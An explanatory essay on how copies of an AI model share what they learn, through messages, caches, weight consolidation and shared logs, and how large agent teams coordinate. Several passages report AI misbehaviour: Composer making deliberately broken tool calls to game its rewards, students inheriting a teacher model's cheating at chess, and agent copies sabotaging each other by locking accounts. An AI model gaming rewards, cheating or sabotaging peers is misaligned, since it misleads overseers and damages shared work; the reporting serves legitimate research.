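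Another advantage of words is that people can read them. If B stops investigating the hardware, a supervisor can look for the message that persuaded it and see that A never checked which machine ran the job. The supervisor can still do this when A passes a cache, if the operator saves the text the cache came from. The agents that Zou and colleagues built never write their intermediate steps as text. A debugging mode converts the steps into words, but someone then has to trust the conversion. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, favours them where agents work closely together, writing messages takes the most resources, and people can interpret the channel well enough to find faults. It also notes that they require access to the inside of both models. A team that rents a model through a commercial service usually doesn't have this access, though the service may reuse caches internally.

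Copies can combine the two methods. A sends B a short message, and the operator keeps A's full transcript. If the 50 minutes looks odd to B, the operator can start a fork of A and ask it B's question. The fork can search A's whole day, which is already in its context. Meanwhile A keeps working and B's context grows by only a few lines, though B still has to notice that there is something to ask.

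## Can what one instance learns be written into the weights of all?

When copy A shares what it has learned through messages, caches or forks, the information stays in some instance's context, where it takes up space and disappears when the session ends. Developers could instead train A's findings into the weights, a process called *consolidation*, so that every later copy has them from the start.

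### The case for pooling weights

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes the best-known argument for sharing learning through weights in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* A machine that learns as a brain does, by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, can teach another machine only by having it imitate the first machine's outputs, which is slow and difficult. Copies of a digital model don't need to imitate one another, because a weight change that works in one copy works in all of them. Thousands of copies can each learn from a different dataset and then share the results "by averaging their weight changes".

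In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their weights. A spoken sentence carries only about 100 bits, according to *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of notes on one of his lectures. By this count, one exchange of weights carries as much information as ten billion sentences. If 10,000 copies each take a different course and then average their weights, all of them know every course.

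*What fully automated firms will look like*, a speculative essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a hypothetical company that relies on the same idea. Its central AI, "mega-Sundar" (named after Google's chief executive), sends out specialized copies of itself and keeps reabsorbing what they learn, much as Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. Patel suggests it could do so through summaries, shared internal state or "surgical modification of the weights", and expects the firm to preserve all of its copies' tacit knowledge.

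### How much is there to share?

Hinton's trillion measures how much the copies send, which can be far more than they have learned. Information theory offers a way to estimate the second quantity. The surprise of a token, in bits, is

surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. A token with an even chance carries one bit. A token the model was certain of carries none, because it had nothing to learn from it.

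Suppose an instance reads a million new tokens, each with about one bit of surprise. It has about a million bits to share, or 125 kilobytes. Storing a change to each of a trillion weights as a two-byte number takes two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Almost all of those bits contain no new information about the world for the receiver, since anyone with the old weights, the same text and the same training program could compute the same change. At 100 bits a sentence, the instance's million bits come to 10,000 sentences. That is a long message, but it contains a million times less information than Hinton's figures suggest.

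Even a million bits is probably too high, because a random file name is very surprising, and so adds many bits, but is usually worthless. On the other hand, the measure ignores the work of reasoning. A proof follows from its premises, so in principle it adds no information, but a copy that receives it doesn't have to search for it.

Hinton's argument is stronger for receiving what other copies have learned. No instance can read everything that a large team writes, but an averaged change to the weights is the same size however many copies contribute to it, and it takes up no context afterwards. It is harder to say how much of what the copies learned is still usable once it is in the weights.

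### Three ways to change the weights

Developers already use averaging to train large models. They put the same weights on many machines, give each machine different data, and repeat three steps:

1. Each machine works out, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would improve the model's predictions on its own data, and by how much. This list of slopes is the *gradient*.
2. The machines exchange their gradients and average them.
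3. Each machine moves its weights a small step in the direction that the average indicates.

Suppose one weight is 0.50. Training on A's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on B's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies end up with 0.51 and are identical again.

In the CEOInterviews excerpt, Hinton calls this procedure "very democratic". Averaging counts every copy equally, which is a drawback for research. If only A, out of 1,000 copies, has used the faulty machine, its data may produce a weight change that no other copy's data produce, and averaging divides that change by 1,000. Developers can compensate by training on A's data many times, but then those data also have more influence on the model's other behavior.

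There is also the question of what to train on. If a model trains on A's transcript, it learns to predict the transcript, including thousands of routine log entries, and may not learn to use what A found out. *Context distillation* aims at the use directly, by training a model to answer without a text as it did with the text. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, describe a version from the technology company ByteDance that needs no other model as a teacher. Applied to A's notes, it would work like this:

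1. The model reads the notes and writes questions for which they might be useful, such as which machine to avoid.
2. It answers each question with the notes in its context.
3. A second copy, the student, gets the same questions without the notes. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities for each next token match the first copy's, and its internal state comes close as well.

The mismatch in probabilities is

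KL = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability of token v with the notes, q(v) is its probability without them, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. If there are four machines, the student might give each of them 25%, while the copy with the notes gives the faulty one 97% and the others 1% each. The mismatch is then about 1.8 bits, and training tries to bring it to zero.

This method has some of the same weaknesses as a message. Somebody has to prepare the notes, and the model has to predict which questions will come up. Zhang and colleagues built their contexts by hand, and the longest had 1,973 tokens, whereas a research instance may produce hundreds of thousands in a day. A log entry that A overlooked wouldn't be in its notes, so it wouldn't reach the weights either.

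The third technique restricts how much of the model can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the most common form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. The original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r, the *rank*, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 add-on has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. An operator can store the add-on separately and switch it on or off, or fold it into W₀.

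If A and B each train an add-on and the operator adds both to the same model, the add-ons can interfere, because each was trained without the other. On a question about the faulty machine, a layer with both add-ons computes W₀x + U_A x + U_B x, where x is the layer's input and U_A and U_B are the two add-ons. A trained U_A without the U_B x term, so if B's add-on responds to the same input, the answer can change, even though each add-on works well alone. Joined caches have a similar problem.

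Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the add-ons one after another, each with all the earlier ones in place, or by pooling the practice questions from several contexts and training once. With either method, A and B would contribute text and the developer would then change the weights in one place, whereas Hinton's copies swap what they have learned with each other.

### The same facts in context and in weights

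A model can often do more with a fact in its context than with the same fact in its weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash texts containing invented facts, either by putting the texts in its context or by training it on them (fine-tuning).

One set of texts described fictional celebrities. The model might learn that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and then have to pick the director's name from four options. It was nearly always right with the texts in its context, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as answers during training, and these celebrities' names had always come before the description. The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as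 "femp are more dangerous than glon". When the facts belonged to a larger system of knowledge, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals.

Lampinen and colleagues remedied this by giving a model the texts in context, having it generate rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning then worked about as well as putting the texts in context, and sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues' practice questions serve a similar purpose. Without such preparation, a developer might train every copy on the sentence "The machine that rounds differently is number 7" and find that the copies can't answer "What is wrong with number 7?"

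Research agents also have to act on what they know. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B on a series of related tasks in each of four environments. One group kept its successful attempts in context, word for word. Another trained an add-on after each round of 16 attempts, making the actions in the better attempts more likely. A third did both. The researchers scored each task before the agent had learned anything from it, so any gain came from earlier tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

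| Tasks | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Repairs to a Python library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Jobs in a file-system app | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measurements in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairs to database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

The agents that learned only in context soon stopped looking up how the apps worked, because their earlier attempts showed them. But they also skipped checks that each new task required. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any query first. When training also updated the agents' weights, they went back to checking and still made few unnecessary lookups. In one task, they had to split an electricity bill among housemates. With context alone, 10 of 16 attempts succeeded, and the agent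 inspected the result of its last change in only 6% of attempts. With training added, all 16 succeeded, and the agent inspected the result in 44%.

This suggests that context is better for facts about a particular environment and weights are better for working habits, but the study used only one small model and streams of 21 to 44 tasks. Weights did slightly better than context in the longest stream, so they might catch up over hundreds of tasks. The training method also mattered. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried a second method that trained the model to imitate the responses it gave when shown a successful attempt or feedback, much as in context distillation. Used alone, this method lowered the average to 27.1%.

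### Forgetting

Training a model on something new can damage what it already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training adjusts the weights to reduce error on the new task, with nothing to protect performance on the old one. Restricting how much the weights can change preserves old knowledge but makes it harder for the model to learn anything new. Researchers have discussed this tradeoff since the 1980s as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

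Zhang and colleagues measured both sides of it. Their consolidation rate is the share of a text's benefit that remains after training, when the text is gone:

CR = (score after training − original score) / (score with the text − original score)

If a model scores 20% alone, 70% with the text and 60% after training, the rate is 80%, because training gained 40 of the 50 points that the text added. The retention rate is instead the share of its performance on other questions that the model keeps after training.

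They taught a 14-billion-parameter model 50 facts one after another. Their best version adds new units to the network for each fact and leaves the old ones unchanged. It also practises questions about earlier facts, so that new training doesn't overwrite them. It finished with a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. The best of five earlier methods reached 28.5% consolidation. With four of the five, 86% to 91% of the final model's answers about the facts fell into repetition or ran to the length limit.

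That is a big improvement, but each fact in this test was a text of 43 to 141 tokens and required about 740,000 new weights. At two bytes per weight, that is roughly 2,600 times the size of the longest text. Results were less reliable for more complicated material. A 20-billion-parameter model kept 91% to 93% of the benefit when it was taught the documentation of one software package at a time, but only 45% to 59% when it was taught all 15 packages together. A 120-billion-parameter model fell much less, from 82–85% to 73–80%.

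Of these tests, the ones on agents' experience were the closest to research, and their results varied most. In a game of household tasks, one model did better after consolidation than with the written advice in its context. In customer-service tasks, the 20-billion-parameter model succeeded 60.3% of the time without advice and 64.7% with it. After consolidation, it succeeded 62.0% of the time with one version of the method and 56.3% with the other, which was worse than having no advice. With that second version, the same model learned all of the advice for the household game, but its performance on general tests fell to 23% of its original level.

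### Traits that nobody meant to teach

A developer who trains a model on one instance's output may pass on more than the text appears to contain. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They use software to discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a student with the same starting weights on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's, an effect called *subliminal learning*.

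The effect can be very strong. In an experiment with politicians, a Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no instruction about him. In a test with pandas, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. But students chose some animals less often after training, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect.

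Subliminal learning matters for copies because shared starting weights make it much stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's internal state can push it towards a trait such as a love of owls. The vector also slightly alters everything else the model writes, including its random numbers. A student with the same weights can best imitate those random numbers by learning the same vector, which brings the love of owls with it. In another model, the same vector has different side effects. Traits that steering couldn't produce, such as a preference for raccoons or giraffes, didn't pass to the student either.

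Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the opening instruction in the prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard instruction mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it, close to the 9% of an untrained model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) confirms that small add-ons transmit traits more strongly, but it also reports experiments in which training all the weights transmitted them, and some evidence of transfer between different models.

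Copies can also pass on skills in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on that teacher's number lists, a student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's. Against a chess program that could be beaten only by cheating, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

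Training a student model on unrelated text is a very inefficient way to share knowledge deliberately. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary mathematical function. A student learned part of the function from 260,000 unrelated texts, but only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each position. When trained on the chosen tokens alone, it learned only the format of the answers.

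Consolidation itself could spread bad habits, even if the training text never mentions them. Suppose an instance under pressure has started to take shortcuts in its experiments, and a developer removes every mention of them from its notes and trains on the rest. In the original experiment, the teacher's preference existed only in its context, and the student still acquired it from text that seemed unrelated to it. Training on the notes could pass on the shortcuts in the same way, and every later copy would then tend to take them. No one has yet tested this with real research notes.

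### Twenty-five days

Most companies avoid these problems by not updating a model while people use it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that, as a result, a system with 500 days of accumulated logs is often no better than it was on its first day.

The programming tool Cursor is an exception. Its developers retrain the Composer model on what users do with its suggestions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The developers collect billions of tokens of conversation, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, test the new version and release it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, this made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

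But Composer learns general habits from this process, and the signal is so noisy that training needs very large batches of data. One user's discovery about one machine would be lost among the billions of tokens. The model also learned to exploit the rewards. The developers had been discarding failed attempts to use a tool, so Composer began to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking questions to avoid risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues changed the rewards to stop both habits, and are now exploring versions for particular organizations.

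Suppose a developer updates a research model more cautiously, every 30 days, and needs 10 days to prepare the data, train, test and release. A finding is equally likely to arrive at any point in the 30 days, so on average it waits 15 days for the next cut-off. Then it waits another 10 for processing:

average delay = 30/2 + 10 = 25 days

The wait can be anywhere from 10 to 40 days. Until it ends, instances can share the finding only through context. A two-week project will usually be over before the weights contain anything learned during it.

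Longer projects benefit more. In a 90-day project, a finding made at a random time could be useful for another 45 days on average. With these delays, the weights can supply it for only about 24 of those days, and copies need a message, a file or a shared context for the other 21.

Updating more often reduces the delay but causes other problems. A key-value cache computed with the old weights doesn't match the new ones, so a running instance has to reprocess its whole context before it can switch. Until every instance has switched, the team consists of two different models.

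### Why keep findings in writing?

Some researchers would rather keep this kind of knowledge in writing than put it in the weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that models are improving at writing and using notes, and that this alone could provide quite useful continual learning during 2026 and 2027. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, proposing a store of written knowledge that belongs to no particular model, because companies replace their agents within months. People and programs can read such knowledge, correct one item at a time, combine items, transfer them to a different model, test them and trace them to their source, whereas knowledge in weights supports these operations weakly or not at all.

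An entry in this store would include the finding, the conditions under which it holds, its source and how well it has been tested. Gao and colleagues give an example from online shopping: when a request times out after a payment, check the order history before trying again. The entry would also list where this applies and which attempts support it.

Copy A's mistaken report that the hardware wasn't at fault shows why this is useful. If a developer had trained that conclusion into the weights, every new copy would have started out doubting the hardware explanation, with no log entry to show where the doubt came from. Correcting it would have taken another round of training. An instance that discovers the mistake in a shared file can change the entry in seconds, though copies that have already read it need to be told.

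Written knowledge has drawbacks too, because it takes up context and an instance has to find it before using it. Gao and colleagues accept that weights are indispensable for skills such as perception and fluent writing, and admit that earlier hand-built stores of knowledge were expensive and never complete. They also think the main difficulty, turning a growing pile of records into something coherent, remains unsolved.

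A reasonable compromise is to wait before consolidating, and then choose lessons that will apply to other projects. The habit of stating where each job actually ran is a good candidate because it would help in any laboratory, whereas the number of the faulty machine may be useless next week if a technician repairs the machine.

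## Do shared weights reduce the communication load of a large team?

A finding can take weeks to reach the weights, so copies have to write down what they learn and read what the others have written. This is easy for two copies but may be hard for a thousand, because in human teams the effort of keeping everyone informed grows faster than the number of people.

### Brooks's law

In the 1960s, Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, a huge project that ran late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

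Brooks's explanation rests largely on two costs of communication. One is training. Newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work, usually from colleagues who then have less time for their own jobs. This cost grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. The other is keeping members informed of each other's work. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n members has

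n(n − 1) / 2

pairs to keep informed. That is 10 pairs for a team of five and 499,500 for a team of 1,000. The larger team has 200 times as many members but almost 50,000 times as many pairs.

### Which cost do the weights remove?

Shared weights remove most of the work of training new team members. A copy that joins a project already knows the programming language, the standard methods and the vocabulary. It still has to learn the goals and the plan, but it can read them in the shared files without interrupting anyone. If the files aren't enough, the operator can fork an instance that already knows the project.

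But the weights contain nothing about the current state of the project, such as who is working on what, which attempts have failed and which version of a file is the latest.

The number of pairs is only the worst case for communication load. The actual load depends on how interdependent the parts of the work are. If each of a thousand copies tests a different program for faults, they hardly need to communicate.

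### A limit even for perfect communication

Dependence also limits how much faster a team can be than one worker. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speedup as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that can be divided and s is the number of workers. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and nine of those hours can be divided, so p = 0.9. Five agents finish the nine hours' work in 1.8 hours, but the remaining hour still takes an hour. The total is 2.8 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even a thousand agents would need slightly more than an hour, so no team can be ten times as fast. The law assumes that communication takes no time, so the limit would hold even if copies could read each other's contexts instantly.

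In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how close teams of copies come to this limit. They gave 20 programming subtasks to teams of one to five agents, all running the same model. In the highly parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten were independent and ten formed a chain. In the highly serial version, 16 depended on one another. For five agents, the limits are 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively.

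When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams reached a speedup of 2.19 on the highly parallel tasks, significantly below the limit. That figure seems to pool teams of different sizes, so it isn't directly comparable with 3.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, considered separately, didn't fall significantly short of the limit. On the serial tasks, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

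Teams did much worse when the agents chose their own subtasks and settled the details by message. The median speedup across all tasks fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents silently overwrote each other's work by editing the same file at the same time, replaced files a teammate had already written, and started subtasks before the parts they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams sent more messages, and in some rounds the agents only exchanged messages.

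All the agents in a team had the same weights, so identical weights don't prevent these conflicts. Mieczkowski and colleagues didn't test mixed teams, so we can't tell whether teams of different models would have had more conflicts.

Assigning the work in advance helped because it reduced what each agent had to know. An agent that chooses its own task has to know what all the others have chosen, while an agent with an assignment can ignore the other assignments. A coordinator needs only about a thousand messages to brief a thousand agents. But to divide the work this way, the coordinator has to know how the parts depend on each other. The researchers had specified these dependencies before the experiment, whereas a research team usually discovers them while working.

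### From sending to reading

With a shared workspace, an instance posts a finding once instead of writing to 999 others, so sending is no longer a problem. Reading becomes the problem instead. If each of 1,000 instances posts 500 tokens an hour (about 375 words), then every hour each instance has

999 × 500 = 499,500

tokens of other instances' posts to read. A window of a million tokens would be full after two hours, with no room left for the work itself. The whole team would write half a million tokens an hour and read half a billion. Doubling the team doubles what each member has to read and quadruples the total, so the workspace alone doesn't escape Brooks's arithmetic.

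Copies on one machine can share a single key-value cache for the log if the log comes at the start of every context, but it still takes up room in each context.

An instance that can spare 20,000 tokens an hour for reading can keep up with 40 others at this rate. In a team of 1,000, something has to filter out 96% of the posts before they reach the instance.

Dividing the team into groups is one kind of filter. Suppose the 1,000 instances form 40 groups of 25. Each instance reads everything from its own group, which is 12,000 tokens an hour, plus a 500-token summary from each of the other 39 groups, which is 19,500. This reduces each instance's reading from 499,500 tokens an hour to 31,500, but each summary leaves out 96% of what its group wrote.

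### A notice board for 1,024 agents

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with no coordinator. It relies on very short posts and a search function. They tested it on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from scratch. The agents can run the original program but can't read its code, and hidden tests check whether their version behaves the same way.

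Each worker posts to the board what it has observed, confirmed, ruled out or started on. An entry can have at most 100 characters, or 300 if it describes a finished change. The software adds every new entry to the other workers' contexts, usually within their current turn. A worker that needs more detail can open a longer version. Reading the full board returns only the latest 2,000 entries, but a keyword search covers the older ones. The instructions describe a failed hypothesis as the most valuable kind of entry, because it keeps others from working on the same idea.

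At about four characters per token, 2,000 short entries take up about 50,000 tokens, well within the workers' limit of 272,000. But with 1,024 workers, 2,000 entries is only about two per worker.

On average across the five tasks, the share of tests passed after six hours rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, Zhan and colleagues used up to 1,024 agents. One agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents added about four percentage points, compared with 17 for going from one to 128.

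The largest run was close to the situation Brooks described. To stop workers from all claiming the same jobs, the software started one worker every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that. About 900 of the 1,024 workers therefore joined after the first hour, and the result was still better than with 128. This is only one task, but it fits the idea that copies need very little training when they join. It is weaker evidence about the value of the notice board, because every run had one.

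A keyword search requires the reader to know what to look for. If copy B suspects the data backups, it will search the board for "backup" and miss an entry about rounding errors on one machine.

### What does reading the log cost?

The best measurements of what a shared log contributes come from a smaller system called DeLM. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave two or four copies of a model a task queue and a log. The queue shows which agent has claimed each task, and the first agent to claim a task gets it. Agents post brief facts and failures to the log as soon as others could use them, and attach files that the others open only if they need to. When an agent reads the log, it sees only the new entries.

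The table shows results on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, such as configuring and debugging computer systems. In the rows with subagents, one main agent delegates work and collects the results.

| Model and setup | Success (%) | Minutes | Cost per task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one agent | 81.7 | 131 | $20.31 |
| With subagents | 80.0 | 139 | $30.88 |
| DeLM, two agents | 93.3 | 65 | $17.91 |
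| DeLM, four agents | 89.2 | 53 | $29.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent | 71.7 | 27 | $9.01 |
| With subagents | 71.7 | 20 | $25.80 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0 | 17 | $13.65 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7 | 13 | $23.90 |

With four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, DeLM was 2.49 times as fast as a single agent. On ten long software tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, DeLM solved 90.8%, 17.5 points more than the best alternative. The samples are small, with three runs of each task.

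Part of DeLM's gain over subagents comes from less waiting. On one task, the main agent in Claude Code spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents, because they could share results only through it. DeLM's agents spent 2% of their time waiting.

Mao and colleagues then removed one feature at a time from the two-agent version. Each removal brought its speed back to roughly that of a single agent (0.82 to 1.09 times as fast). Hiding who was working on what slowed it the most, to 0.87 times with GPT-6 Astra and 0.82 times with Claude, because the agents claimed overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured a similar speed, 0.88 times, for teams that chose their own subtasks. In one run of the complete system, an agent was adjusting the ports of an optical device when it read that another agent had claimed the same job. It stopped its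 search and went back to working on the material.

Removing any one of these features lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points, while the complete system was 12 to 13 points more accurate than a single agent. So most of the accuracy gain didn't depend on any one feature, though the speed gain depended on all of them.

Reading the log accounted for a small share of the total cost in teams this small, but the share grew with the team. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, it was 9.2% with two copies of GPT-6 Astra and 17.7% with four. For Claude Opus 5.5, the shares were 1.9% and 3.7%. If the cost of reading relative to other work kept doubling whenever the team doubled, reading would account for about 46% of the total cost with 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra and 13% with 16 copies of Claude. Teams would presumably need a stricter filter before they grew that large.

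Mao and colleagues also tried rebuilding pandoc. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.0% of the tests after two hours, about the same share as 128 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol passed in Agensh after six hours. The comparison is loose because the models and systems differ, but it suggests that a few copies of a better model can replace a very large team.

### Work that needs little talk

More messages between agents don't necessarily help. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with a lead agent that delegated work to others. In most experiments, a worker received its assignment, did the job and reported back, with no other communication. They then gave every agent a tool for messaging any other running agent.

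The workers rarely messaged each other. In the strongest teams, 84% of messages went to the lead and only 4%, less than one per task, passed between workers, even when the instructions told them to collaborate. Scores didn't change noticeably for teams running the two stronger models, but teams running the weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 4.4 to 7.1 points.

Every worker already sent the lead a report when it finished, so this doesn't mean that communication was useless. Most of the extra messages were status updates on the same work. The tasks were also small enough for one lead to keep track of everything, which wouldn't be true of a project with a thousand agents.

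Workers were used most efficiently when they explored the unknown program before anyone wrote code. Teams that delegated only this stage scored as well as teams that delegated every stage, at half the cost. With a strong lead and cheaper workers, two explorers raised the score by 3.2% over a single agent, and 16 raised it by 7.1%. Adding programmers beyond four didn't help, because they split the code into more files for the lead to fit together. Unlike programmers, who have to agree on how their parts will connect, explorers can report facts without knowing what the others have found.

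Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which 45 copies of a model shared a forum while searching for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Copies of Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way using 27 million tokens, while independent copies, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the 266 flaws were outside the directories assigned to the independent copies. Inside those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum wasn't essential because one agent's missed flaw didn't harm another agent's work.

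### Too much alike

When copies have to divide work among themselves, identical weights can increase how much they need to communicate. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a computer game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a program for rendering realistic images or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate with each other, but they still pursued similar projects and ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents with no way of coordinating sent 2.4 million requests to a shared job queue, which accepted 117 of them.

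People with different backgrounds would probably spread out more without discussing it. Copies need a difference in their contexts to separate them, but a very small one can be enough. If every copy has the same list of 30 jobs and its own number from 1 to 30, each can take the job with its number without sending a message. In Zhan and colleagues' system, an ID number is the only difference between the workers' initial instructions. Numbers are no longer enough once the list changes during the project and copies have read different versions of it.

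The same uniformity may make a shared log easier to search. Copies that independently choose the same branch name will probably also describe a fault in similar words, so a keyword search by one copy should find more of what another wrote. No one seems to have tested this.

Anthropic ran the game-building swarms for 12 hours with 10 to 80 agents. As the swarms grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the common version, and that share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 proposals and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still completed most of its changes.

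Agents communicate less when each keeps to its own files, which works as long as the files don't depend much on each other. Fixed roles also cut communication, and Epoch AI notes that developers often use them to coordinate agents. In the game experiment, though, neither prescribed roles nor a designated chief executive made much difference, and the games were poor in every version.

Copies also need to know each other's instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model it tested, the copies soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other, for example by locking each other's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Each copy could have predicted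 the others' behavior by working out what it would do with a different target language, but only if it first considered that they might have one.

Compared with doing the work itself, communicating also takes more effort for agents than for people. A one-hour meeting can save a human team weeks of work. According to Anthropic, passing on context takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it. If A can test a setting in 2,000 tokens, and B would need 2,000 tokens to find and read A's earlier result, B might as well repeat the test. Some duplicated work in a team of copies is therefore reasonable when the task is small, but this reasoning doesn't extend to repeating a three-hour training run.

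### How the big mathematics runs shared results

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest documented team. In September 2026, agents running an unreleased model proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start, under a smooth outside force. The successful group of about 10,000 agents took 88 hours.

OpenAI divided its agents into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. It asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. After a while, it used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. It also gave the agents the solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. Results therefore passed between groups as summaries, much as in the arithmetic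 with 40 groups of 25, though one of OpenAI's groups was far larger.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. A team of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs of agents. If each message went to a single agent, there was one message for every 18 pairs, so most pairs never communicated directly.

The benefit of a shared record is clearer in Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, but no one had written a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude wrote one in 11 days. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts had failed because the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A platform from DAPLab, a Columbia University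 group, solved this problem. DAPLab (2026) reports that agents without a shared map of the proof also duplicated each other's work.

The platform, Prove2Me, keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which, and agents use it to choose what to prove next. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can search for a result instead of proving it again. The finished proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, or about 440 lines per theorem. To use a theorem, an agent needs only its statement, because Lean has already checked the proof. Most research has no program to check results, so a reader who wants to rely on one has to look at how someone obtained it.

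Lean can't check whether an unproved statement is worth attempting, so the agents also had to review each other's statements. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, describes a false lemma that passed one agent's review on the last day. Before anyone tried to prove it, a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. Both reviewers had the same weights, so their different verdicts came from the work each had done.

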